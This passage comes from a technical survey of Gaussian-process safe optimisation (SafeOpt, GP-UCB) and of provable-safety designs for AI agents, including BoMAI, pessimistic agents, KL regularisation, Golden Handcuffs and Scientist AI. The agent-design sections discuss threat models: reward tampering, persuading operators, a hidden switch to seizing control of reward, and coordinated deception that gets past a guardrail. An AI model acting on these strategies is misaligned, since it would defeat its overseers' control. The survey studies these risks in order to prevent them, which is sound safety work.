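Each term has weight $w_q$ and describes a pattern that repeats with period $1/\mu_q$ and loses its regularity over a distance of about $1/\sqrt{v_q}$. Wilson and Adams fitted ten such terms to the first 200 months of carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Training effectively removed three terms, and the remaining seven included a yearly cycle. The readings for the next 301 months all fell within the forecast's 95% range. Four standard kernels fitted the first 200 months equally well but forecast the rest less accurately.

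Even this kernel takes some expertise to interpret. The yearly cycle appeared at a frequency of 1.08 cycles per month, which is indistinguishable in monthly data from 0.08 cycles per month, or one cycle every twelve months. Another large peak, at exactly one cycle per month, partly represented the average level of the series.

The Automatic Statistician, a project of the 2010s, built kernels by adding and multiplying simple ones for trends, cycles and smooth variation, and then described the result in English. Wilson and Adams warn that although adding kernels has a clear meaning, many other ways of combining them change the prior in ways that are hard to identify. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *How to improve the interpretability of kernel learning*, argue that no model is interpretable by nature, because experts in the subject have to supply the interpretation. Tracing a prediction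 to its cases also helps less as the number of cases grows, because nobody can read a list of a million weights, even though it accounts for the prediction exactly.

### How wrong a prediction can be

The norm turns the standard deviation into a guarantee. With noise-free readings, the error at $x$ is at most $\|f\|$ times the posterior standard deviation $s(x)=\sqrt{v(x)}$. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, extend this to noise that never exceeds a size $e$. They split the error into the part that would remain with perfect readings and the part that the noise adds. If the norm is at most $B$, then

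$$|f(x)-m(x)|\;\le\; s(x)\sqrt{B^2-c}\;+\;e\sum_i |w_i(x)|$$

where $w_i(x)$ is the weight on reading $i$ and $c$ is the part of $B^2$ that the data must already have used up. In the one-reading example, let $B=1$ and $e=0.3$. The true value at $x=0$ is then at least 0.7, so $c=0.7^2/1.1\approx0.45$. At $x=1$ the error is at most $0.82\times0.74+0.3\times0.55\approx0.77$, and the true value lies between −0.22 and 1.32. This holds with certainty if the two limits are correct.

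When the noise has no strict limit, the guarantee has to allow some probability $\delta$ of failure. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe a bound that a program can evaluate. For normal noise whose variance $\sigma^2$ is at most 1, the error stays within $b\,s(x)$ at every input and after every reading, with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

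$$b=B+\sqrt{\ln\det(I+K/\sigma^2)+2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With one reading, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives $b=1+\sqrt{2.40+5.99}\approx3.9$ standard deviations.

These bounds assume a fixed function with a finite norm, whereas the posterior probabilities assume a function drawn at random from the prior. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) note in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* that, for the usual kernels, a random draw is so rough that its norm is infinite with probability one, so the bounds do not apply to it. However, Kanagawa and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, the draws belong to a slightly larger class of rougher functions, and kernel ridge regression still learns functions of that roughness at the best possible rate.

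### Searching for the best option

Srinivas and colleagues study how to find the highest point of an unknown function by trying inputs one at a time. On each trial, their algorithm, GP-UCB, picks the input with the highest upper limit, $m(x)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,s(x)$, where $\beta_t$ grows slowly with the number of trials. Its regret $R_T$ is the total shortfall over $T$ trials compared with choosing the best input every time.

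Their proof has three steps. With a suitable $\beta_t$, the function stays inside its range everywhere with probability at least $1-\delta$. The upper limit at the chosen input is then at least as high as the best value of the function, so the shortfall of any trial is at most the width of the range there, $2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,s(x_t)$. Finally, wide ranges can't keep turning up, because a trial at an uncertain input yields a lot of information, and $T$ trials can yield at most some total $\gamma_T$. Together these steps give

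$$R_T\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}\;T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T}$$

For a linear function of $d$ inputs, $\gamma_T$ grows like $d\log T$. For the bell-shaped kernel in the example, it grows like $(\log T)^{d+1}$. In both cases the average regret per trial shrinks to zero. The result also holds for a fixed function of limited norm, but the bound for GP-UCB is then weaker, growing like $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$, according to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020).

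GP-UCB does not check whether an input is safe to try. Suppose the inputs in the example are machine settings from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5, and an output below −0.5 would damage the machine. With limits set two standard deviations from the mean, the highest upper limit is 2.20, at $x=1.5$. GP-UCB would try that setting next, even though its lower limit of −1.61 is below the damage threshold.

### SafeOpt

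Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed SafeOpt for problems in which a single bad trial is unacceptable, such as choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal injuries. The user supplies a safety threshold and at least one setting known to be safe. Each round then has four steps:

1. Calculate the range of plausible values for every setting, and keep only the part that overlaps with all earlier ranges.
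2. Add a setting to the safe set if a nearby safe setting has a lower limit so high that the function can't fall below the threshold over the distance between them. This step uses a known limit on the function's slope.
3. Within the safe set, mark the settings that could still be the best and those whose trial could enlarge the set.
4. Try the marked setting with the widest range, and update the Gaussian process.

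In one variant, a setting also counts as safe if its own lower limit is above the threshold. For flying robots, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses a version that needs no limit on the slope.

We can apply that version to the example with a threshold of −0.5 and a range of two standard deviations. At $x=0.5$ the lower limit is $0.80-2\times0.54\approx-0.28$, so the algorithm is allowed to try that setting. At $x=1$ the lower limit is $0.55-2\times0.82\approx-1.08$, so that setting is not allowed. The allowed settings are therefore 0 and 0.5, and the algorithm tries 0.5 because its range is wider. If the reading there is 0.8, the lower limit at $x=1$ rises to −0.48 and that setting becomes allowed. With a reading below about 0.78, it would not.

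Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting within a chosen margin of the best it can safely reach. The number of trials this takes grows with the size of the reachable set and with the inverse square of the margin. If a better setting lies beyond a stretch of harmful ones, SafeOpt will never cross to it. As explained in the section on AIXI, an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything, including what might destroy it. SafeOpt avoids this by seeking only the best setting it can safely reach and by relying on what its user already knows about the function.

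### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem doesn't support the rule of thumb of using two standard deviations. A range can be reliable at each point separately and still fail somewhere. Cardelli and colleagues give the example of ten independent points that are each safe with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten are safe is about 0.2. SafeOpt needs its ranges to hold for every setting and every round at once.

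Sui and colleagues take their multiplier from Srinivas and colleagues. It is the square root of $2B^2+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)$, where $B$ is again the limit on the norm. In the second round of the example, with $B=1$ and a 5% chance of failure, it is about 190 standard deviations. An algorithm with ranges that wide would never leave its starting point. Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation used a heuristic instead, such as a fixed multiplier of 2, 3 or 4. The guarantee then no longer holds, and their simulations show that unsafe trials can result.

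The newer bounds are much tighter, but the conclusion still depends on the user's assumptions. The table lists the lower limits after the first reading.

| Rule for the range | Lower limit at $x=0.5$ | Lower limit at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | −0.28 | −1.08 |
| 3.9 standard deviations (norm at most 1, 5% chance of failure) | −1.30 | −2.63 |
| Certain bound, norm at most 1, noise at most 0.3 | 0.16 | −0.22 |
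| Certain bound, norm at most 2, noise at most 0.3 | −0.46 | −1.15 |
| Certain bound, norm at most 3, noise at most 0.3 | −1.02 | −2.00 |

Both settings are safe if the norm is at most 1 and the noise at most 0.3, so in that case the rule of thumb was too strict. If the norm could be as high as 3, neither setting is certified, and the rule of thumb was too lenient. The 3.9 rule gives a valid lower limit of −2.63, but this adds nothing, because with this kernel a norm of at most 1 already means that the function never goes below −1.

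The data can't determine the function's norm, because for any larger norm, some function with that norm fits the data equally well. Fiedler and colleagues call the need for a bound on the norm a central obstacle to real-world use. Reed and colleagues are more optimistic and cite a technique for bounding it, but any such technique requires some prior knowledge of the function.

SafeOpt's guarantee rests on these assumptions:

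- The user knows at least one safe setting at the start.
- The function has a finite norm under the chosen kernel, including its length-scale, and the user knows a limit on that norm.
- The user knows a limit on the slope, in the versions that rely on one.
- The noise averages zero and stays within a known size.
- The multiplier comes from the theorem.
- The function stays the same over time, and trying one setting doesn't change what the others would do.
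- The machine carries out the chosen setting exactly. Cardelli and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't cover small errors in applying it.
- The measured number captures everything that matters for safety.

The last assumption can fail for the robot with a ceiling camera. SafeOpt can keep the camera's score above a threshold, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the floor itself. The assumption that trials leave the other settings unchanged excludes much of what a general agent does, since its actions usually alter its situation. Both assumptions can be reasonable for a machine with a few adjustable settings and a reliable sensor.

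Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm LoSBO rests its safety argument on a limit on the function's slope instead of its norm. An engineer can often justify a slope limit from physics. If the noise is at most 0.3 and the slope at most 1, a reading of 1 at $x=0$ means that the function is at least 0.7 there and above −0.5 wherever $|x| < 1.2$. The Gaussian process only guides the search, so a badly chosen kernel makes the search slower but not unsafe. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) also uses a limit on the slope to decide which settings are safe.

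### How general a kernel can be

A kernel is universal if its functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. The bell-shaped kernel in the example is universal. This is a much weaker property than the universality of a "universal prior", because it doesn't limit how much data the learner needs.

Kanagawa and colleagues review how fast error can fall as data grows. For functions of $d$ inputs with smoothness $r$ (roughly, the number of derivatives they have), the mean squared error after $n$ readings shrinks like $n^{-2r/(2r+d)}$, and no method achieves a faster rate on all such functions. Ignoring constants, a mean squared error of 0.01 with $r=2$ takes about 300 readings for one input, 10 million for ten inputs and $10^{52}$ for a hundred. Each additional input multiplies the number of readings needed by about 3.2.

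A prior with the wrong smoothness makes this worse. Suppose a function of one input has smoothness 1. With a matching prior, the same calculation gives about 1,000 readings for an error of 0.01. With a prior of smoothness 3, the guaranteed rate requires 10 million.

Very smooth functions are easier, and Srinivas and colleagues describe their regret bound for the bell-shaped kernel as depending only weakly on dimension. It grows like $\sqrt{T(\log T)^{d+1}}$, so the number of inputs, $d$, affects only the power of the logarithm. But with 20 inputs, and again leaving out constants, this is larger than the trivial bound of $T$, which assumes one point of regret on every trial, until $T$ reaches about $10^{41}$.

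Universal kernels can also miss patterns that people find obvious. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) showed 40 people a short stretch of a sawtooth line and of a staircase, and asked them to continue each. Many people continued the sawtooth, but a Gaussian process with a spectral mixture kernel soon returned to its prior average, much as the prediction in the small example returns to 0 at $x=3$. A short program can print an endless sawtooth, so a universal prior would learn the pattern quickly. The spectral mixture kernel can extrapolate a pattern far, as it did with the carbon dioxide readings, but here it had only a few data points from a line with sharp jumps.

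Wilson and colleagues then inferred a kernel from people's answers, and it produced reasonable continuations. Learning the kernel makes the method more general but requires its own inductive bias. Wilson and Adams note that if every possible kernel were equally likely, we could learn almost nothing from a single dataset about which one is right. The guarantees above also assume a fixed kernel, so they don't describe how neural networks learn their own features of the input.

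### The cost of an exact answer

The exact formulas require the full table of similarities. For a million data points, the table has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each, and solving the equations takes about $10^{18}$ operations. The fastest supercomputers can do that in about a second, but the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of data points, so a billion points would take them about 30 years. *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project* (Rathore, Frangella and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for direct methods at around 10,000 points.

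Larger problems require an algorithm that improves an approximate solution step by step without storing the whole table. Rathore and colleagues start with a method that repeatedly picks a random block of data points, solves the equations for that block and corrects the corresponding weights. Larger blocks speed up convergence but take more computation to solve, so their algorithm, ADASAP, replaces each block's table with a simpler approximation. It also divides the work among several graphics processors and uses momentum from earlier steps.

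ADASAP's developers ran it on 331 million records of taxi journeys, in blocks of 165,000, and describe this as a scale nobody had reached before. The full kernel matrix, which has an entry for every pair of records, would have filled almost 900 petabytes. This is far more data than exact methods can handle, though still far less than the trillions of examples that language models learn from. ADASAP also reached lower errors than two leading alternatives on a dataset of household electricity use with more than a million records.

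Their main theorem shows that in the simpler method, which solves each block exactly, the estimated mean converges quickly on the broad patterns in the data and more slowly on fine detail. The theorem doesn't bound the error in the variance, and SafeOpt's decisions depend on the variance as much as on the mean. If an approximation makes the variance slightly too small, SafeOpt can certify a setting that it would reject using the exact formula, so a safety proof at this scale would have to include the approximation error in its ranges.

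## Safety proofs for cautious Bayesian agents and predictors

SafeOpt's user must supply a safe starting setting and a limit on how wildly the function can vary. Nobody can supply the equivalent for an agent that runs a business or writes code on the internet. For such agents, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and others have studied the rule that an agent should hand control to a mentor (a trusted human or system) or decline to act when it can't rule out disaster in an unfamiliar situation.

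A broad prior suits this rule because it always contains some hypothesis under which the next new thing is fatal. Under a dogmatic prior, such a hypothesis can stop AIXI from ever trying a better action. Most of the designs below use these hypotheses deliberately and leave exploration to the mentor.

### The boxed agent

The earliest design mainly removes the agent's motive for interfering with its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a computer and an operator in a sealed room. The computer runs an agent called BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), and the operator rewards it for its answers. The episode ends when the operator leaves, and BoMAI chooses its actions only for the reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who leaves after the episode's last reward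 has been given. Power outside the room therefore can't increase the reward BoMAI acts for, even if it could find a way to get that power.

A human mentor explores for BoMAI by taking over some episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns about as much reward as the mentor would, or more.

BoMAI may be unsafe if it is wrong about where its reward comes from. Suppose one world-model reads the reward from the operator's keypad, and another reads it from a log on an outside server that has always matched the keypad. Both fit every episode so far, but the second would give BoMAI an incentive to tamper with the server. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that penalises world-models for the memory they need. They assume that any accurate model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true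 one, because it has to represent more of the world. If this holds and the penalty is severe enough, BoMAI will very probably end up planning only with harmless models.

The evidence for this assumption is thin. Among programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use rises with the size of the environment, but this does not show that false beliefs about reward require extra memory. The proof also holds only in the limit. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that rewards stop when the door opens.

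BoMAI also has an incentive to convince the operator, whether or not its answers are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this fault by trial and error, provided that the agent has no goals outside the room. Designers can easily train a neural network on episodic rewards. The memory penalty is harder to apply, because a network uses one set of weights for everything it models, and nobody can tell how much memory a particular belief uses.

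### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that needs no sealed room. It ranks its world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their weights add up to more than a fraction $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among those models. Suppose a delivery robot has three world-models:

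| World-model | Posterior | Value of the familiar route | Value of a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises average reward takes the new route, which averages 0.81 against 0.58 for the familiar route. With $\beta=0.8$, the pessimistic agent considers only model A and also takes the new route. With $\beta=0.95$, it considers model B as well, the new route's worst case is 0, and the agent takes the familiar route. With $\beta=0.98$, it considers all three models. Every option then has a worst case of 0, so the agent hands over to the mentor.

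The agent also hands control to its mentor at random times, with a higher probability when the mentor might do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. In the long run, the agent picks the better action more than half the time.

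The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened, provided that a program can recognise it within the computing limits set for the world-models. Let $\mu_E$ be a world-model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until $E$ happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no data can change their relative weight. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays among the models that count. Causing $E$ then has a worst case of 0, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

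$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$.

The designers don't have to define the disaster or even think of it, but the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If $w(\mu_E)$ is $2^{-1000}$, $\beta$ has to be within about $10^{-303}$ of 1 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter answer that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the weight of the true world-model. If that weight reaches 1/2 and describing $E$ adds 20 bits, $\beta$ still has to be within five billionths of 1. They don't say how quickly requests for help would die away.

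These results assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models and that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor. A universal prior makes both assumptions mild, but nobody can run an agent that uses one. The designers must also trust the mentor not to cause $E$. This is less demanding than asking a supervisor to veto bad actions, because people can avoid a dangerous sequence of actions without being able to recognise it.

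The list of weighted world-models is the hardest thing to reproduce in a neural network, because a network normally gives one set of predictions. The usual substitute is an ensemble of separately trained networks, but an ensemble of ten can't represent a world-model with a weight of a few billionths.

### Staying close to an imitation of people

Developers of language models use a simpler form of caution. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the model for departing from the pretrained base model, which imitates human writing. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average evidence, in bits, that the new policy's actions came from it rather than from the base model. If the base model gives an action a probability of 1/1,024 and the new policy always takes it, the penalty is 10 bits. If the base model were a perfect copy of a trusted person, any limit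 on the penalty would rule out everything that person would never do.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a Bayesian imitator doesn't offer the same protection. Suppose a person would never press a certain button. An imitator with limited data can't be sure of this, so it gives pressing the button a probability of 0.001. A policy that also presses the button with probability 0.001 is at distance zero from the imitator but infinitely far from the person.

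Reinforcement learning can exploit this doubt. For every model of the person's behaviour, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ and predicts reward-maximizing behaviour afterwards. If $E$ has never happened, both models fit the data equally well, so the imitator must give the second at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first, where $\Delta$ is the number of extra bits. A policy that waits for $E$ and then maximizes reward therefore incurs a total penalty of only about $\Delta$ bits over its whole life.

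As an example with invented numbers, suppose $\Delta$ is 50 and the designers allow an average penalty of 0.01 bits per action. The budget for a million actions is then 10,000 bits, and the switch to reward maximisation uses 0.5% of it. The switch is dangerous if near-maximal reward requires taking control of the reward, as the argument in the section on AIXI suggests it does for capable agents.

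$\Delta$ includes the length of a description of $E$, the length of the reward function, and the length of a number that depends on the target reward and the history so far. Cohen and colleagues find this last length hard to interpret, though a suitable choice of target can shorten it. More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest events will already have happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

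The theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator with a preference for short programs. It applies to a language model only as far as the model also tends not to rule out simple behaviour in new situations. Cohen and colleagues propose regularising to a different imitator, which asks for help when it is uncertain what the person would do. This changes the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". But that imitator is also intractable, so nobody can yet test the proposal at scale.

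### How the Golden Handcuffs agent works

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain this caution from an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, for a large $L$. After long experience of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

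Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.8 per step from its routine. A new scheme would give 1 per step with probability 0.999, and otherwise the lowest possible reward forever. If the lowest reward is 0, the scheme's expected reward is 0.999 per step and the agent adopts it. If the lowest reward is $-L$ with $L=1{,}000$, the expected reward is about −0.001 per step and the agent keeps to its routine.

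At each step the agent follows this procedure:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a turn at the controls (a rollout), the mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise the agent calculates the highest value it can expect from any policy. If this is −1 or less, a mentor takes over for the step.
3. With probability $\eta(t)$, a randomly chosen mentor begins a rollout of $H(t)$ steps.
4. If no mentor has taken over, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

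The second step is the safety override. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to permanent disaster, its expected value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. The override therefore applies whenever $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$, or about 0.2% for $L=1{,}000$.

The rollouts in the third step let the agent learn from strategies it would never try. Ebtekar and Cohen use the schedule

$$\eta(t)=t^{-1/3},\qquad H(t)=\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$$

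where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At step one million with $\gamma=0.9$, a rollout starts with probability 1% and lasts about 23 steps. The agent therefore acts for 99 steps on average between rollouts, and mentors act for $23/(99+23)$, or 19%, of the time. Leaving the safety override aside, the schedule gives these shares:

| Step | Chance of starting a rollout | Rollout length, discount 0.9 | Mentors' share, discount 0.9 | Mentors' share, discount 0.99 |
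|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 10% | 12 steps | 56% | 93% |
| One million | 1% | 23 | 19% | 70% |
| One billion | 0.1% | 35 | 3.3% | 26% |
| One trillion | 0.01% | 46 | 0.5% | 4.4% |

An agent that takes one step per second reaches a million steps in 12 days and a billion in 32 years. At that point, a human mentor would still control it for about 48 minutes a day, at random times. An agent that plans further ahead needs much more help, because each rollout has to last long enough to show the results of the mentor's strategy.

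### What the Golden Handcuffs theorems guarantee

With this schedule, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the expected number of steps among the first $T$ at which some mentor would do better than the agent by at least $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. For small $\varepsilon$, such steps therefore make up a vanishing share of the total. The result excludes mentors whom the agent almost never picks. Cohen and Hutter's earlier result had no such rate and covered only one mentor.

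The proof requires that the true environment has positive prior weight and never gives a negative reward. It also compares the agent with mentors who start from the agent's current position, so, again, being stuck in the mineshaft does not count against the agent.

The safety theorem doesn't depend on the true environment's weight. Take an event $E$ that a short program can recognise from the history of actions and percepts. The universal prior includes programs that match ordinary experience until $E$ first happens and then give $-L$ for ever. As with $\mu_E$, no data can count against them while $E$ has not happened. Once an action brings $E$ about, the probability of permanent disaster is therefore at least about $2^{-K(E)}$, up to a constant factor, where $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises $E$. If

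$$L\;\ge\;2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a constant $C$ that depends only on the universal machine, the action's value is −1 or less. The agent never chooses such an action, because if every available action were that bad, the override would already have given control to a mentor. So the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. With a larger $L$, the protection lasts beyond the first occurrence. If $L$ is 100 times the minimum, the agent also leaves the second to the ninth occurrence to the mentors.

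For the robot with a ceiling camera, covering the lens is a simple event. If neither the robot nor any mentor has ever covered it, a large enough $L$ stops the robot from doing so, even though nobody has told it that this is cheating. The theorem does not cover harm that leaves no trace in the robot's history, because no program could recognise such harm from that history.

The agent treats harmless novelty the same way. For example, it is more likely to call a mentor at step $2^{20}$ because that number has a short description, as in Hutter's sunrise example. More seriously, Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent may never achieve a good outcome that requires superhuman skill no mentor has.

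Every extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the required $L$. If $K(E)+C$ is 21 bits, $L$ is about two million, and a one-in-a-million chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the override. Such a large $L$ makes the performance guarantee very weak. With one mentor, a discount factor of 0.9 and a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound on the agent's total squared shortfall is worse than the trivial bound until about $10^{48}$ steps. The bound on the expected number of safety overrides over the agent's whole life is about 15 billion. The theorem therefore allows a mentor to act at every one of the first billion steps, whatever the rollout schedule. The agent may do far better than these bounds, but only experiments could show it.

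The mentors have to be safe in whatever situation the agent leaves them. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks its constraints, and that a mentor who later takes over might be unable to stop it.

They hope that neural networks resemble Solomonoff induction closely enough for engineers to adapt existing training methods. With neural networks, the hardest assumption to meet is lasting uncertainty about new situations. A network that has only received rewards between 0 and 1 has no evidence that a reward of −2,000,000 is possible. It would still have to assign such a reward a one-in-a-million probability, and do so in all the right situations.

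### An oracle that vetoes actions

Another approach is to build a system that only predicts, and to use it to predict whether an agent's next action would do harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, derives upper bounds on the probability of harm under the true but unknown hypothesis. The method searches for plausible hypotheses that predict harm, and rejects the action if harm is too likely under them.

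Suppose three hypotheses have posteriors of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and assign an action harm probabilities of 0.1%, 40% and 2%. The posterior-weighted average is about 3%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow the action. But if the second hypothesis is true, the real risk is 40%. A cautious oracle reports 40% and blocks the action.

Such a limit holds only if the true hypothesis is among those the oracle still considers plausible. A step in Cohen and Hutter's proof shows how to make this likely. If the data come from a hypothesis in the prior, the probability that its posterior ever falls to a hundredth of its prior weight is at most 1%. An oracle that never discards a hypothesis above that level therefore keeps the true one with at least 99% probability. However, a broad prior leaves many alarming hypotheses above the level at first, so the oracle may block almost everything until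 the data have ruled them out.

The search is the hardest part for a neural network. It requires probabilities for whole hypotheses about the world, including alarming ones that ordinary training would not reward the network for representing.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea of a predictor without goals into a design called Scientist AI. They set out requirements and a safety argument but haven't built the system. Its Predictor takes a question in ordinary language and returns a probability.

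The first aim is to stop the Predictor from imitating people. A preliminary step labels each item of training data as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or a "communication act". If a Flat Earth website claims that the Earth is accelerating upward, the dataset records only that the website made the claim. Whether the claim is true becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from the rest of the data. Likewise, if someone writes that they want to avoid being shut down, the Predictor treats the text as evidence about the writer rather than as something to imitate.

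The training objective $J$ measures how far the Predictor $Q$ is from the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. It is zero only if $Q$ matches the posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues use the term consequence-invariance for the requirement that nothing that happens after the system releases an answer may influence training or the choice of which version to keep. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its answers, but training never rewards it for causing them.

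Publishing a prediction can sometimes make it true. For example, a forecast that a bank will probably fail can start a run on the bank, while a reassuring forecast can prevent one, so either may prove accurate if published. In such cases, software around the Predictor chooses between the forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit.

The same software contains a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold. But small rises can add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.1 and the effects accumulate, a harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 69% likely. Bengio and colleagues must therefore separately assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the Predictor matched the posterior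 exactly.

### Why coordinated deception should be rare

A trained Predictor will never match the posterior exactly, and its errors might happen to serve a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set amount. Their main theorem is

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

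When randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their score on $J$, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. Given these definitions, the proof takes only a few lines, so the safety argument depends on whether the product of the two quantities is small.

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that causing harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm is a severe decline in 100 initially healthy users. Causing it might require the Predictor to wrongly approve 100 replies to each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because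 of consequence-invariance. Training doesn't reward harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only through accidental correlations with something it does reward.

Bengio and colleagues say that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small only because it treats the errors as independent. A single rule, such as "after event $E$, call every reply safe", can produce all 10,000 errors. In the theorem on imitation, the corresponding rule takes only $\Delta$ bits. If random initialisation favoured simple rules in the same way and the rule took 50 bits, the share of dangerous Predictors would be around $10^{-15}$. That is still tiny, but training could then make them common by favouring them by a large but no longer absurd factor.

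They acknowledge that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors line up with directions in which $J$ hardly changes. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it. The bound on $C_{\text{bad}}$ is probably the hardest of their assumptions about a neural network to establish, since nobody can calculate it. A fallback result avoids this assumption. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then as safe as the posterior with its guardrail. That result holds only in the limit and requires the network to approximate an intractable posterior, including on questions unlike any in its training data.

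Both results measure harm by the posterior's own estimates. Bengio and colleagues point out that whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard is a separate question. The argument about manipulated universal priors raises a related doubt, because the posterior's own forecast would be false. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior that truly models a malicious agent would assign a high probability to the harm it causes, which would make the guardrail stricter. This works if the hypothesis predicts the harm openly, but Christiano's manipulators would write false data about the decision that matters, so the posterior could assign a low probability to harm.

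The guarantees also cover only the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding software to call other tools, including an untrusted agent whose actions the Predictor checks. The whole system may then be an agent even though the Predictor isn't. They leave the safety of such systems to future work, along with misuse, adversarial questions and interactions between several Predictors. Training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the incentive to influence the world that the design is meant to remove.

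## Experiments with small working versions

Researchers have to leave something out of an ideal learner to turn it into a program that runs. Controlled tests can show how much the omission reduces performance, because the researchers choose the task and often know the best possible score. Researchers have run such tests for AIXI, Solomonoff induction and control with Gaussian processes, using toy games, artificial sequences and machines with a few adjustable settings.

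### A version of AIXI that plays games

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) presents MC-AIXI-CTW, built by Joel Veness and colleagues, as the first practical agent derived from AIXI. It replaces the universal prior with context tree weighting, a method from data compression, and plans by sampling possible futures instead of planning exactly.

Context tree weighting treats the agent's history as a string of bits and assumes that each bit depends on at most the previous $D$ bits. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies how far back to look. One tree might look only at the last bit if it was 0, and at the last two if it was 1. The predictor averages over all such trees:

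$$\xi(x)=\sum_{T}2^{-\Gamma(T)}\,P_T(x)$$

$\Gamma(T)$ is the length in bits of the tree's description, and $P_T(x)$ comes from counting how often a 1 followed each context. If $D$ is at least 2, the tree that uses no past bits takes 1 bit to describe and gets a weight of 1/2. The tree that always uses just the previous bit takes 3 bits and gets a weight of 1/8. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, but a recursive formula computes the whole sum, and the computation per bit grows only linearly with $D$.

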